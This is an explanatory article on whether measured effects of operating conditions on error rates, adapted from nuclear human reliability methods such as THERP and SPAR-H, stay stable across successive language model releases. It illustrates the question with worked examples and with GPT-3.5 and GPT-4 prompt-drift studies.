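# Do measured effects of operating conditions on AI error rates hold from one model to the next?

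## Condition multipliers and what it means for one to be stable

To estimate the risk of a technical system, engineers need a failure probability for each of its parts. For pumps and valves, they can take it from failure records. For people, they use human reliability analysis, a method used mainly in nuclear power for estimating how often a person will err in a given task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of the work in such systems, so engineers need failure probabilities for them too.

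A language model's error rate varies with the conditions it runs under. It may err more often when the prompt has a different layout, when the input is very long, when a tool it calls returns an error, or when a user spreads a request over several messages. Researchers can measure these increases, but each measurement describes only the model tested, and developers replace their models every few months. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of a measured increase will hold for the next model.

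Stability matters because of how analysts calculate risk. In probabilistic risk assessment, they combine the likelihood of adverse events with the severity of their consequences, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes the same for AI systems. Analysts usually calculate the likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. If the error probability for one step is three times too low, the calculated likelihood is also three times too low.

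Human reliability analysts usually take a standard error value for the type of task and adjust it for context factors such as time pressure or training, commonly called performance-shaping factors (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024, *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*). SPAR-H, a method widely used in the US nuclear industry, has eight of these factors. *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method in Production Systems* (Jamshidi and Sadeghi, 2021) reprints the SPAR-H values for available time. The method multiplies the nominal error probability by ten if the operator has barely enough time, and by 0.01 if the operator has more than fifty times the time required. Analysts reuse such multipliers for decades, across industries and technologies, though whether they should is disputed.

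### The formula

For a language model the same idea looks like this:

**error rate of model *m* under condition *c* = baseline error rate of *m* × multiplier of *c***

The baseline error rate is the share of tasks the model gets wrong under a stated reference setup, for example short inputs in the developer's recommended format with every tool working. A condition is a feature of the input or setting that a tester can vary without changing the task. The condition multiplier is the error rate under the condition divided by the same model's baseline error rate on the same tasks. The condition raises the error rate if the multiplier is above 1 and lowers it if the multiplier is below 1.

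The formula implicitly assumes that the multiplier depends only on the condition *c*, but every measured multiplier also depends on the particular model *m* that was tested. An analyst who applies the old model's multiplier to the new model's baseline ignores that dependence on *m*.

In an invented example, an insurer uses a model to check claims, and the operating condition is that the claim is inside a file of several hundred pages. The old model gets 2% of claims wrong when they come alone and 6% of the same claims wrong when they are in a long file, so the multiplier is 3. The new model gets 0.5% wrong when they come alone, so applying the same multiplier gives a forecast of 1.5% for long files. The insurer handles 10,000 long files a year, and a later check misses one error in ten, which costs the insurer money.

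| Case | Baseline | Long files | Multiplier | Errors a year | Costly errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, measured | 2% | 6% | 3 | 600 | 60 |
| New model, forecast | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 | 150 | 15 |
| New model, if length has stopped mattering | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| New model, if length matters more | 0.5% | 4% | 8 | 400 | 40 |

If the measured rate is 0.5%, the insurer has overestimated the risk threefold and may be paying people to double-check long files that are no riskier than short ones. If the rate is 4%, the insurer gets 40 costly errors a year instead of the 15 it expected, and it would have approved a system that makes twice as many as the 20 it tolerates.

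Even in the bad case, the new model has a lower error rate on long files than the old one (4% against 6%), so the upgrade was worth making. The forecast failed because the baseline error rate fell to a quarter of its old value while the rate on long files fell by only a third. A multiplier can therefore grow even when no condition gets harder in absolute terms.

A wrong multiplier also matters less when the condition is less common. If a fifth of all claims arrive in long files, the overall error rate is the baseline times (0.8 + 0.2 × multiplier). That gives 0.7% with a multiplier of 3 and 1.2% with a multiplier of 8, a much smaller gap than for long files alone. Measured multipliers are also noisy. On 1,000 test tasks, a baseline of 0.5% is five errors and a rate of 4% is forty, so two baseline errors more or fewer would move the multiplier from 8 to roughly 6 or 13.

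Multiplying the baseline error rate by the condition factors can give impossible results when the baseline is high. With a factor of 3, a model that errs on 40% of tasks would err on 120% of them. The formula that Jamshidi and Sadeghi give for human error avoids this. If *p* is the nominal error probability and *K* is the combined factors, the adjusted probability is *pK* / (*p*(*K* − 1) + 1), which never exceeds 1. This multiplies the odds of an error, the ratio of errors to successes, instead of the error rate. For a baseline of 40% and a factor of 3, the result is 67%. For the insurer's 0.5%, it is 1.49%, against 1.5% from simple multiplication, so the choice of formula hardly matters at low error rates. High baselines also limit how large a measured multiplier can be, since a model that already fails half the time cannot have an error-rate multiplier above 2. Multipliers from a weak old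 model and a strong new one are therefore not quite comparable, whatever the condition's effect.

When several conditions apply at once, human reliability analysts multiply their factors together, which further assumes that bad procedures raise a stressed operator's error rate in the same proportion as a calm one's. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), a framework that uses language models to simulate teams of human operators, criticises treating factors as "fixed multiplicative modifiers applied to nominal error rates" when in a real event they interact and change. The same doubt applies to a language model's own errors. If long input triples a model's errors and a failing tool doubles them, a sixfold increase for both together is a guess until someone tests the combination.

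### Direction, order and size

"The effect held up in the new model" can mean different things. A stable *direction*, the weakest reading, means that the condition still hurts or still helps. A stable *order* means that several conditions still rank the same from mildest to worst. A stable *size* means that the multiplier keeps its value. The invented multipliers below are for an old model and three possible successors.

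| Condition | Old model | Successor A | Successor B | Successor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt format | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Long input | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Failing tool | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 |

With successor A, every condition still raises the error rate, so direction holds. Order does not, because failing tools have gone from the worst condition to the mildest. Successor B keeps both direction and order, but every multiplier has changed size, and an analyst who reused the old multiplier of 4 for failing tools would forecast twice the true error rate. With successor C, the three conditions rank exactly as before, but the changed format now lowers the error rate, so order holds and direction does not. Only stable size guarantees the other two, since multipliers that keep their values also keep their direction and order.

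An analyst can use each of these kinds of stability. Stable direction is enough for a design rule such as "keep inputs short where possible", and for a list of conditions to test. If order is stable, a team with a limited testing budget knows which condition to test first. Neither is enough for a forecast like the insurer's 1.5%, which needs stable size, or at least some idea of how much the size tends to vary. The three are easy to confuse. If a study finds that long inputs still cause more errors in the newest models, it has established direction, but people may then cite it as though the old percentages still applied.

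### What changes from one model to the next

A release is one fixed version of a model as its developer publishes it. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of development, usually under a common name with a rising number. Because of the shared name, an analyst may treat a new release as the same component in better repair. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, where they class AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, in which each new version is meant to outperform the last. They also warn that developers and operators need to check every subsystem for failures when a new version comes out, including data, computing infrastructure, code and human interaction as well as the model.

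Developers aim to improve on the baseline error rate with each release, but this doesn't guarantee that the multipliers will stay the same, and many changes between releases could affect them. New training data may contain far more of one prompt format than the old data did. A new training method may reward the model for working through a problem before it answers, which could alter its response to an instruction to do so. Changes in architecture, the internal design of the network, can affect how the model handles long inputs. Developers may also change the default settings for how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, how long an answer may run, and how much reasoning the model does when nobody specifies an amount. Even if the model is identical, the software that runs it may round its numbers more coarsely to save money, or wrap the user's text in a different template. Developers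 of commercial models seldom publish enough detail for an outsider to tell which of these changes affected a given multiplier.

A model can also change without getting a new name. Developers often let customers choose between a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same, and a general name that points to whichever version is current. A silent update is a change to the model behind a general name that customers aren't told about. After one, a multiplier recorded under that name may describe an earlier model. Dated versions help, though the serving software and default settings around them can still change.

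The other difficulty is that developers retire old versions, and once a hosted version is gone, nobody outside the company can run it. An analyst therefore has to compare the old and new multipliers on the same tasks while both models are available. After that, the analyst has only the old test records, and can't make a like-for-like comparison if those hold an average score without the individual tasks. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because the analyst can keep a copy.

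Skogstad and colleagues write that when an AI system is free to learn and change, any analysis of its behaviour is "quickly outdated". They were describing a plant where people work alongside such a system, but their point applies equally to a purchased model that its developer replaces twice a year.

### Who has proposed performance-shaping factors for AI

The clearest proposals concern cars. In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) treat a driver and the car's driving software as a team and look for a machine counterpart to each human factor. Attention becomes the way the car's electronics divide computing resources among sensing, planning and control. Fatigue and physical fitness become "resource availability", which covers worn sensors, memory and energy. Experience becomes "system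 maturity", which covers the data the software has been exposed to, its test results, and the range of situations in which it may drive. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme to driverless fleets monitored by remote operators.

The translation mixes baseline error rates with operating conditions, which the multiplier formula separates. System maturity describes the software itself, so its effect belongs in the baseline error rate of a given release. Weather, traffic density and road geometry, also on the list, are conditions because a tester can vary them while the software stays fixed. This distinction is clearer for software than for human operators, whose experience varies from person to person and from year to year. The 2025 paper comes close to explaining why when it notes that vehicles in one fleet should show no individual variation.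 All copies of a release share the same multipliers, and an update changes them in every copy.

That paper lists factors and argues that they are relevant, but it gives no multipliers. It acknowledges that "validation remains a challenge" because so few people have collected data on remote supervision.

Other proposals are less developed or take a different approach. Skogstad and colleagues say that, if analysts keep to the traditional methods, the ideal solution would be new task types and context factors made for AI systems. However, those factors would modify the probability of a human error by someone working with the AI. Human Reliability, a consultancy, wants to extend SHERPA, a method for listing the possible errors in each step of a task, to explicitly cover the failure modes and influencing factors of non-human agents. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a risk analysis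 of people and AI running industrial processes together, applies a long list of influences, from noise to mental fatigue, to human operators but none to the AI. It takes the AI's failure probabilities from an equipment database and fills the gaps with expert judgement. Mishra and colleagues also apply measures from equipment reliability, such as failure rates and the mean time between failures, to system status data from platforms such as OpenAI.

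No published risk analysis appears to have measured condition multipliers on an AI component, put them into a risk model and then checked the result against what the component did. The measurements and the risk models exist in separate literatures.

The closest existing measurements to condition multipliers come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models as agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) on two benchmarks. They ran the tasks under baseline conditions and again with injected tool failures, with altered tool interfaces or reordered data fields, and with reworded instructions. For each kind of disturbance, they divided accuracy under the disturbance by baseline accuracy and capped the ratio at 1, so a condition that improves accuracy is recorded as having no effect.

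This is a ratio of successes, but a risk analyst needs a ratio of errors, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the insurer's bad case, the old model's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, a ratio of 0.959, and the new model's falls from 99.5% to 96%, a ratio of 0.965. By that score the new model is slightly more robust, but its error multiplier is 8, compared with 3 for the old model. To convert an accuracy ratio into an error multiplier, an analyst needs the baseline accuracy *A*. For an accuracy ratio *R* below the cap, the error multiplier is (1 − *R* × *A*) / (1 − *A*).

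## Human error multipliers: where they come from and how well they carry over

Human reliability analysts still use multipliers from the early 1980s. The numbers have stayed the same partly because some of the effects are constant, but more because researchers have not remeasured many of them. Their long use is therefore weak evidence that human factors are more stable than AI factors.

### How THERP and SPAR-H arrive at an error probability

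The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of Alan Swain's work in the early 1960s at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used parts of it in its 1975 study of reactor accidents. Swain and Guttmann published the complete method in 1983 as the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

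An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, looks up an estimated error probability for each, and adjusts it for the circumstances. The estimated probability of getting a step of a short written procedure wrong is 0.001. For a skilled operator working step by step, the stress multiplier is 2 under a heavy task load, which raises the probability to 0.002, and 5 under extreme threat, which raises it to 0.005. The estimated probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event falls with time, from 0.1 after 20 minutes to 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour.

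THERP takes a lot of training to use, so a team at the Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H for the NRC as a simpler alternative. They released it in 1995 under another name and revised it in 1999 and 2005. They replaced THERP's long list of tasks with two types, diagnosis (nominal error probability 0.01) and action (0.001), and used eight factors to represent everything else about the situation. The 2005 values below come from *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007). Blackman co-wrote the first version of the method.

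| Factor | Bad conditions | Good conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 if barely adequate | 0.1 or 0.01 |
| Stress | 2 if high, 5 if extreme | none |
| Complexity | 2 if moderate, 5 if high | 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
| Experience and training | 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | 0.5 |
| Procedures | 5 if poor, 20 if incomplete, 50 if missing | 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics and interface | 10 if poor, 50 if missing or misleading | 0.5 |
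| Fitness for duty | 5 if degraded | none |
| Work processes (management, plant culture, teamwork) | 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

If there isn't enough time, or the operator is unfit for duty, analysts skip the multiplier and treat the error as certain.

Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault in barely adequate time (SPAR-H multiplier 10), under high stress (2), in a moderately complex situation (2) and with poor procedures (5). The combined multiplier is 200, and applying it to the nominal error probability of 0.01 gives 2, which is impossible. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H analysts therefore use a corrected formula that multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. The nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, an error probability of 0.67. If the plant brings its procedures up to the nominal standard, the combined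 multiplier falls to 40 and the error probability to 0.29. Poor procedures therefore raise the error probability here by a factor of only 2.3. In an otherwise ordinary diagnosis, they would raise it by a factor of five, from 0.01 to 0.05. An analyst who wants to reuse a "multiplier of 5" needs to know whether it applies to the probability of an error or to the odds.

### Where the multipliers came from

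The SPAR-H developers used expert judgment to match each level of each factor to the closest THERP entry. For complexity, they chose THERP's figures for responding to several alarms at once. The probability of a wrong response is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six, so a moderately complex task has a multiplier of 2 and a highly complex one a multiplier of 5. An analyst who rates a confusing maintenance job as highly complex is therefore using a multiplier derived from responses to six simultaneous alarms.

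THERP doesn't clearly separate diagnosis from action, so a THERP value usually matched only one of SPAR-H's two task types. The developers mostly applied the multiplier to both. The alarm figures, for instance, describe actions, but the complexity multipliers of 2 and 5 apply to diagnosis too. The developers also sometimes departed from THERP's figures for diagnosis where it had them. THERP gives an error probability of 0.25 for diagnosis under extreme stress, while SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 gives 0.05. SPAR-H therefore already applies multipliers from one kind of task to another without measuring them in the new one.

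Some multipliers are based on much less evidence. For fitness for duty, Boring and Blackman report that there was little empirical evidence, so in 1995 the developers chose a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25. For crew dynamics, the developers reasoned that bad communication would be about as harmful as poor training or missing procedures, so they used the same multiplier, 10. They later brought both factors closer to HEART and CREAM, two European methods with their own tables. THERP doesn't lower error rates for good conditions, so most of the multipliers below 1 come from expert judgment alone.

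THERP's own numbers are estimates too. Swain and Guttmann (1980) derived the error probabilities in the draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* from related performance measures and experience. The final handbook acknowledges a shortage of data on extreme stress, since it is difficult and ethically awkward to expose people to that much fear in an experiment.

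The same error probability can yield very different multipliers, depending on the baseline it is divided by. THERP's table on the use of written procedures has an entry of 0.05. In 1995 the SPAR-H developers matched this entry to diagnosis with poor procedures and divided it by the nominal error probability for diagnosis, 0.01, which gave a multiplier of 5. By 2005 they had matched it to action with no procedures, and dividing by the nominal error probability for action, 0.001, gave a multiplier of 50.

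The published multipliers haven't been especially stable either. Of the fourteen levels other than "nominal" that appear in both the 1995 and 2005 versions, seven changed value for at least one type of task. The multiplier for missing procedures rose from 10 to 50. The one for poor crew dynamics, renamed "work processes", fell from 10 to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. Having far more time than necessary had no effect in the 1995 version but cuts the error probability a hundredfold in the 2005 version. Boring and Blackman attribute the revisions to expert judgment and closer matching with existing tables, and they don't suggest that operators had changed. The two nominal error probabilities stayed the same.

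One of the revisions also shows why combined multipliers may be unreliable. In 1995, a single factor covered stress, complexity and workload, and its highest multiplier short of certain failure was 5. The developers later split that factor, giving stress and complexity separate multipliers of up to 5 each. The combined multiplier for an extremely stressful and highly complex task therefore rose from 5 to 25, even though the two conditions often occur together and the original 5 was meant to cover both. The 2005 documentation acknowledges that the factors may overlap and may not multiply as the method assumes. Takao, Takeda and Kitada were still working on that problem in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (2022).

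### Why analysts reuse them

It is reasonable to expect the effects themselves to be stable, because human memory and attention don't change much from one generation of operators to the next. Nuclear plant operators also have similar training and licensing and follow written procedures, which limits how differently two people can do the same job. A new hire is therefore roughly another draw from the same population, which we can't assume of a new language model release.

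That argument is about the true effect of a condition, though, and is little evidence that the number in the table is right. If extreme stress really multiplies errors by 15, then the table's multiplier of 5 was wrong in 1983 and is wrong by the same amount now, because human nature is stable.

Analysts also have practical reasons to use shared tables. Serious errors are rare, so a single plant can't collect enough of them to calculate its own multipliers. Shared tables also help different analysts reach similar answers, so regulators can compare plants more easily. Both are good reasons to have a convention, even if nobody has measured the values accurately.

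The population argument also gets weaker when the job changes. In *Expert Judgment in Human Reliability Analysis*, Paltrinieri and Øien describe the Petro-HRA project, which set out to develop a method for offshore oil and gas, starting from SPAR-H. They expected that adapting SPAR-H might require expert judgment, and researchers in the petroleum industry later suggested changes to its factors, levels and multipliers. These researchers were still studying humans under much the same kinds of stress, but they didn't assume that the nuclear values would carry over unchanged. Jamshidi and Sadeghi object more generally that the weight of each factor should vary with the type of system and its environment, whereas SPAR-H uses one set of weights for all of them.

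### Checks against people at work

Jamshidi and Sadeghi also provide rare data for checking the multipliers. They studied a lathe workshop with three workers, rated each job on SPAR-H's eight factors, and counted errors as the workers repeated each job at least 100 times. They wanted to train a neural network to predict the error rates and didn't compare the rates with SPAR-H's forecasts. That comparison is easy to make from their ratings with the nominal error rate of 0.001 for actions and the corrected formula. Five of the fifteen jobs are enough to show the pattern.

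| Job | Combined multiplier | SPAR-H forecast | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.0025% | 3% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.25% | 9% |
| 11 | 125 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 15,000 | 94% | 18% |
| 5 | 375,000 | 99.7% | 20% |

The forecasts rank the jobs fairly well. The three jobs with the lowest forecasts also had the three lowest error rates, the job with the highest forecast had the highest, and the rank correlation across all fifteen is about 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). But the forecast differences between jobs are far too large. The combined multipliers differ by a factor of 15 million between the easiest and hardest jobs, while the observed odds of an error differ by a factor of about eight. A different nominal value wouldn't help, since it would shift all the forecasts up or down together.

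This is weak evidence against SPAR-H as its developers meant it to be used, because they designed it for nuclear plants and the sample is three people in one workshop. The paper's two lists of error rates also differ slightly (job 5 is at 20% in one and 22.3% in the other), and some of the ratings look extreme for lathe work. Still, the paper shows how quickly errors in individual multipliers compound when an analyst multiplies eight of them.

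The best-known test with nuclear operators is the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared human reliability analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews dealt with two versions of a ruptured steam generator tube, which leaks radioactive water into the plant's clean steam system. One crew failed to identify and isolate the leak in the time allowed in the simple version, and seven failed in the harder version, where a second fault hid some of the usual signs.

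That makes a multiplier of 7, but one more failure in the simple version would have halved it. The harder scenario also changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 7 came from complexity and how much from the missing information. An analyst could defend using SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for high complexity, its 50 for misleading instruments, or both. So it's not surprising that the teams' predictions for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and that teams sometimes disagreed even when they used the same method. The direction of the effect was clear enough, but the estimated size depended a good deal on who did the analysis.

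Regulators and research institutes have responded by collecting more data. The NRC compiled IDHEAS-DATA, which combines records and simulator results from nuclear plants with records from other industries, published experiments and expert judgment. It is broader than anything available in 1983, but much of it is still judgment. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reprints sample rows about operators handling an emergency. If the operators have a mistaken expectation of what is going on, the probability that they dismiss critical information rises from 0.0016 to 0.25, a multiplier of 156, and the probability that they stop collecting information too early rises from 0.00035 to 0.0082, a multiplier of 23.

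So the same condition has almost seven times the effect on one task as on the other. All four probabilities come from expert judgment, so this shows only what the experts believed. But if they were even roughly right, a table that gives each condition a single multiplier for all tasks is too crude.

Two other programmes gather data from simulators. SACADA, which the NRC developed with a nuclear plant in Texas, records how crews perform during regular simulator training and the conditions they face. HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, is a framework for extracting errors and their context from simulator records. Korean researchers have used such records to estimate the effects of individual factors with logistic regression, which models the odds of an error. This comes much closer to measuring a multiplier than matching entries in an old table does.

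Measuring a human error multiplier is difficult because it takes many errors. Suppose the baseline error probability is 0.001 and extreme stress multiplies it by 5. With 10,000 attempts in each condition, researchers would expect 10 errors without stress and 50 with it, and the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier would run from about 2.5 to 10. If a simulator session contains 100 such steps, testing one factor at one level takes 200 sessions with full crews. Simulators also can't reproduce the fear of a real accident, which the extreme-stress multiplier is supposed to capture. With a language model, a tester can run 20,000 short tasks in a day and repeat the whole experiment when the next release comes out. Multipliers for models are therefore far easier to check than those for people, though they may turn out to be less stable.

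### From control panels to screens

The closest human equivalent of a new model release is probably the move to digital control rooms. In older plants, switches, meters and alarm tiles each have a fixed place on the wall. In newer ones, operators sit at workstations, move between screens, follow procedures on a computer and operate equipment through on-screen controls. The operators come from the same population, but much of their work has changed, and so have the errors they can make. For example, they can now open the wrong display and act on it, which is a different mistake from choosing the wrong switch on a panel.

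SPAR-H's interface multipliers come from the older kind of plant. The multiplier of 10 for a poor interface is based on THERP's error probabilities for valves, 0.001 if the label is clear and 0.01 if it is ambiguous. The multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface is based on manual controls that work against strong expectations, such as a switch that turns the opposite way from what most people would assume. Neither derivation covers menus, overlapping windows or displays that an operator has to search for. The multipliers might still be about right for a badly designed screen, but only an analogy supports using them there.

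In the 1995 version, the multiplier for poor ergonomics depended on the plant's generation. It was 5 in an old plant, 3 in a plant with upgraded equipment and 2 in a new one. The later revisions dropped this distinction and use 10 for every plant, which is five times the 1995 value for a new one.

A proper test would have comparable crews do the same task in both kinds of control room, with and without the same bad condition, such as a procedure with a missing step. If errors tripled in both rooms, the multiplier would have carried over, even if the baselines differed. South Korea's newest reactors have digital control rooms, and researchers there have used simulator data from them to estimate new error probabilities for on-screen controls. Analysts can use these estimates to check whether the baseline has changed. Testing the multiplier would also require data on the bad condition in both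 kinds of room, and therefore several times as many observations of errors that are already rare.

### How much of the stability is measured

Researchers have mostly observed the direction of these effects, not their size. Crews did worse in the harder scenario at Halden, and the workshop's worst-rated jobs had more errors than its best-rated ones. There is some evidence for the order of the effects, but it comes from only three lathe workers. There is no good evidence that any SPAR-H multiplier has kept its value from one generation of operators or equipment to the next, because hardly anyone has measured the same multiplier twice. The stress multipliers have stayed the same since 1983 because the developers copied them from THERP and left them unchanged. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, list scarce high-quality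 data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's persistent limitations.

Human multipliers may still be more stable than those of language models. The population argument is a good one, and a careful series of simulator studies might well find that the effect of poor procedures has barely changed in forty years. But human reliability analysts have used the same multipliers for decades and have seldom had enough data to test them, so a risk analyst shouldn't cite their practice as proof that multipliers carry over for that long.

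## Prompts carried from one release to the next

Since 2023, several research groups have run the same set of prompts, the written instructions given to a model, on successive model releases. Human reliability analysts rarely have repeat measurements of this kind. Two prompts can set the same task in different words or in a different order, and a model usually makes more errors with one than with the other. A company that has spent weeks finding the better prompt wants it to stay better when the developer replaces the model.

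### Four prompts on five GPT-3.5 models

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, a routine task in content moderation. OpenAI released the models between March 2022 and September 2023 and classes all five as GPT-3.5.

The simplest of their four prompts tells the model to classify the text and reply only with the label, and then gives the text. Another has the same instruction after the text. A more detailed prompt first explains that toxic comments can contain curse words, sound condescending or make people angry. The last one adds two labelled examples, one toxic and one not, to the simple instruction. The researchers ran all four on 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and on 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They set the temperature, which controls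 how much randomness goes into each word, to zero. These are the accuracies on Civil Comments:

| Model | Released | Instruction first | Instruction last | Detailed | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
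| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

With the simple prompt as the reference, the condition multipliers are:

| Model | Baseline errors | Instruction last | Detailed | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 19.7% | 2.10 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.8% | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
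| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 23.3% | 1.10 | 0.36 | 1.15 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 32.9% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 31.2% | 1.54 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The detailed instruction lowered the error rate on all five models, but the size of the reduction varied. It removed 78% of the errors on gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and only 14% on the next model. The examples lowered the error rate on four models and slightly raised it on one.

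Putting the instruction last doubled the oldest model's errors compared with the simple prompt. The multiplier then fell with every release, reaching 0.78 in June 2023, so the change now reduced errors. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released later, had a 31.2% error rate with the simple prompt. Applying the June multiplier would have predicted a 24% error rate with the instruction last, but the actual rate was 48%. Extrapolating the downward trend would have given an even less accurate forecast.

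Adjusting the odds of an error instead of the error rate, as SPAR-H does when several factors are adverse, also gives 24%. Sampling error doesn't explain the result either. If we treat the error counts as independent samples, the 95% interval for the multiplier is about 0.68 to 0.89 on the June model and 1.38 to 1.73 on the September model.

The ranking of the prompts changed too. Of the four, the detailed instruction was the best on the first four models, but on the last one it was 8.7 percentage points behind the prompt with examples. Ma and colleagues treated every pair of models as a possible update, which gives ten updates on each of the two datasets. Of these twenty updates, 55% helped some prompts and hurt others. All twenty involve the same five models, so the 55% describes this family but is a poor estimate for updates in general.

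### What limits the toxicity results

Only 41 of the 1,000 Civil Comments are toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, and none of the twenty combinations of model and prompt did that well. With error rates this high, most errors must be false alarms. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct mislabelled 482 comments, at least 441 of them were harmless comments it called toxic. The multipliers therefore depend heavily on how readily each prompt gets each model to answer "toxic".

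In the GitHub set, 43% of the discussions are toxic. The multiplier for placing the instruction last on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is 0.57 there, compared with 1.54 on Civil Comments. The multiplier for the detailed instruction falls from 1.18 on the oldest model to 0.63 on the newest, so on GitHub even the direction of its effect changed, although the early differences are only a few errors out of 174. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on Civil Comments and lowered it by 16.8 on GitHub, as would be expected if the newer model labeled fewer comments toxic. Ma and colleagues suspect a change in training method. An analyst should record false alarms and misses separately, because a multiplier for the two combined can change when the share of toxic comments does.

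Three of the five models are text-completion models, which continue whatever text they receive, and the other two, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, are chat models. On Civil Comments, each prompt moved the error rate in the same direction on all three completion models. OpenAI was about to retire text-davinci-003, so its users had to move to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A team that carried over the figure of 1.35 for the instruction placed last would have forecast 42% errors, fairly close to the measured 48%. The same team would have forecast 14% for the detailed instruction, but the measured rate was 27%. Some of the instability therefore comes from comparing completion models with chat models, but some remains among the completion models.

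The two chat models are dated versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, and developers who used that general name got the newer version without being told. With the newer version, accuracy on Civil Comments fell 9.6 points for the simple prompt and rose 4.1 points for the prompt with examples.

The study covers one kind of task, with one wording of each prompt, so it can show that multipliers sometimes fail to carry over, but not how often.

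### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of model drift, has the same structure. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On two maths tasks, it tested each version with and without an instruction to think step by step. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. The other was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The figures below are the resulting error rates and multipliers.

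| Task | Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-4, March | 40.4% | 16.0% | 0.40 |
| Primes | GPT-4, June | 49.0% | 48.9% | 1.00 |
| Primes | GPT-3.5, March | 49.5% | 50.4% | 1.02 |
| Primes | GPT-3.5, June | 39.6% | 23.8% | 0.60 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4, March | 73.0% | 16.4% | 0.22 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4, June | 68.0% | 64.8% | 0.95 |
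| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5, March | 67.8% | 69.4% | 1.02 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5, June | 72.4% | 51.8% | 0.72 |

Within three months the instruction had stopped working on GPT-4 and started working on GPT-3.5. Applying GPT-4's March multiplier for primes to June would have forecast 19% errors, but Chen and colleagues measured 49%. GPT-4's average reply in the prime test shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and only gave an answer. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction in both months, but in March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards.

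The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the study's first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology. That version used 500 numbers, all prime, and its headline result was that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* also reported this result. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so they considered all the models about equally bad at the task. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from the long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. They argued that the behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

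The revised study, which the table above draws on, has 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version calls 98.7% of the numbers composite. The objection still has some force, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about four in five composites in that range are easy to spot because they are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. Much of the March version's 84% may come from spotting easy composites and answering "prime" for the rest.

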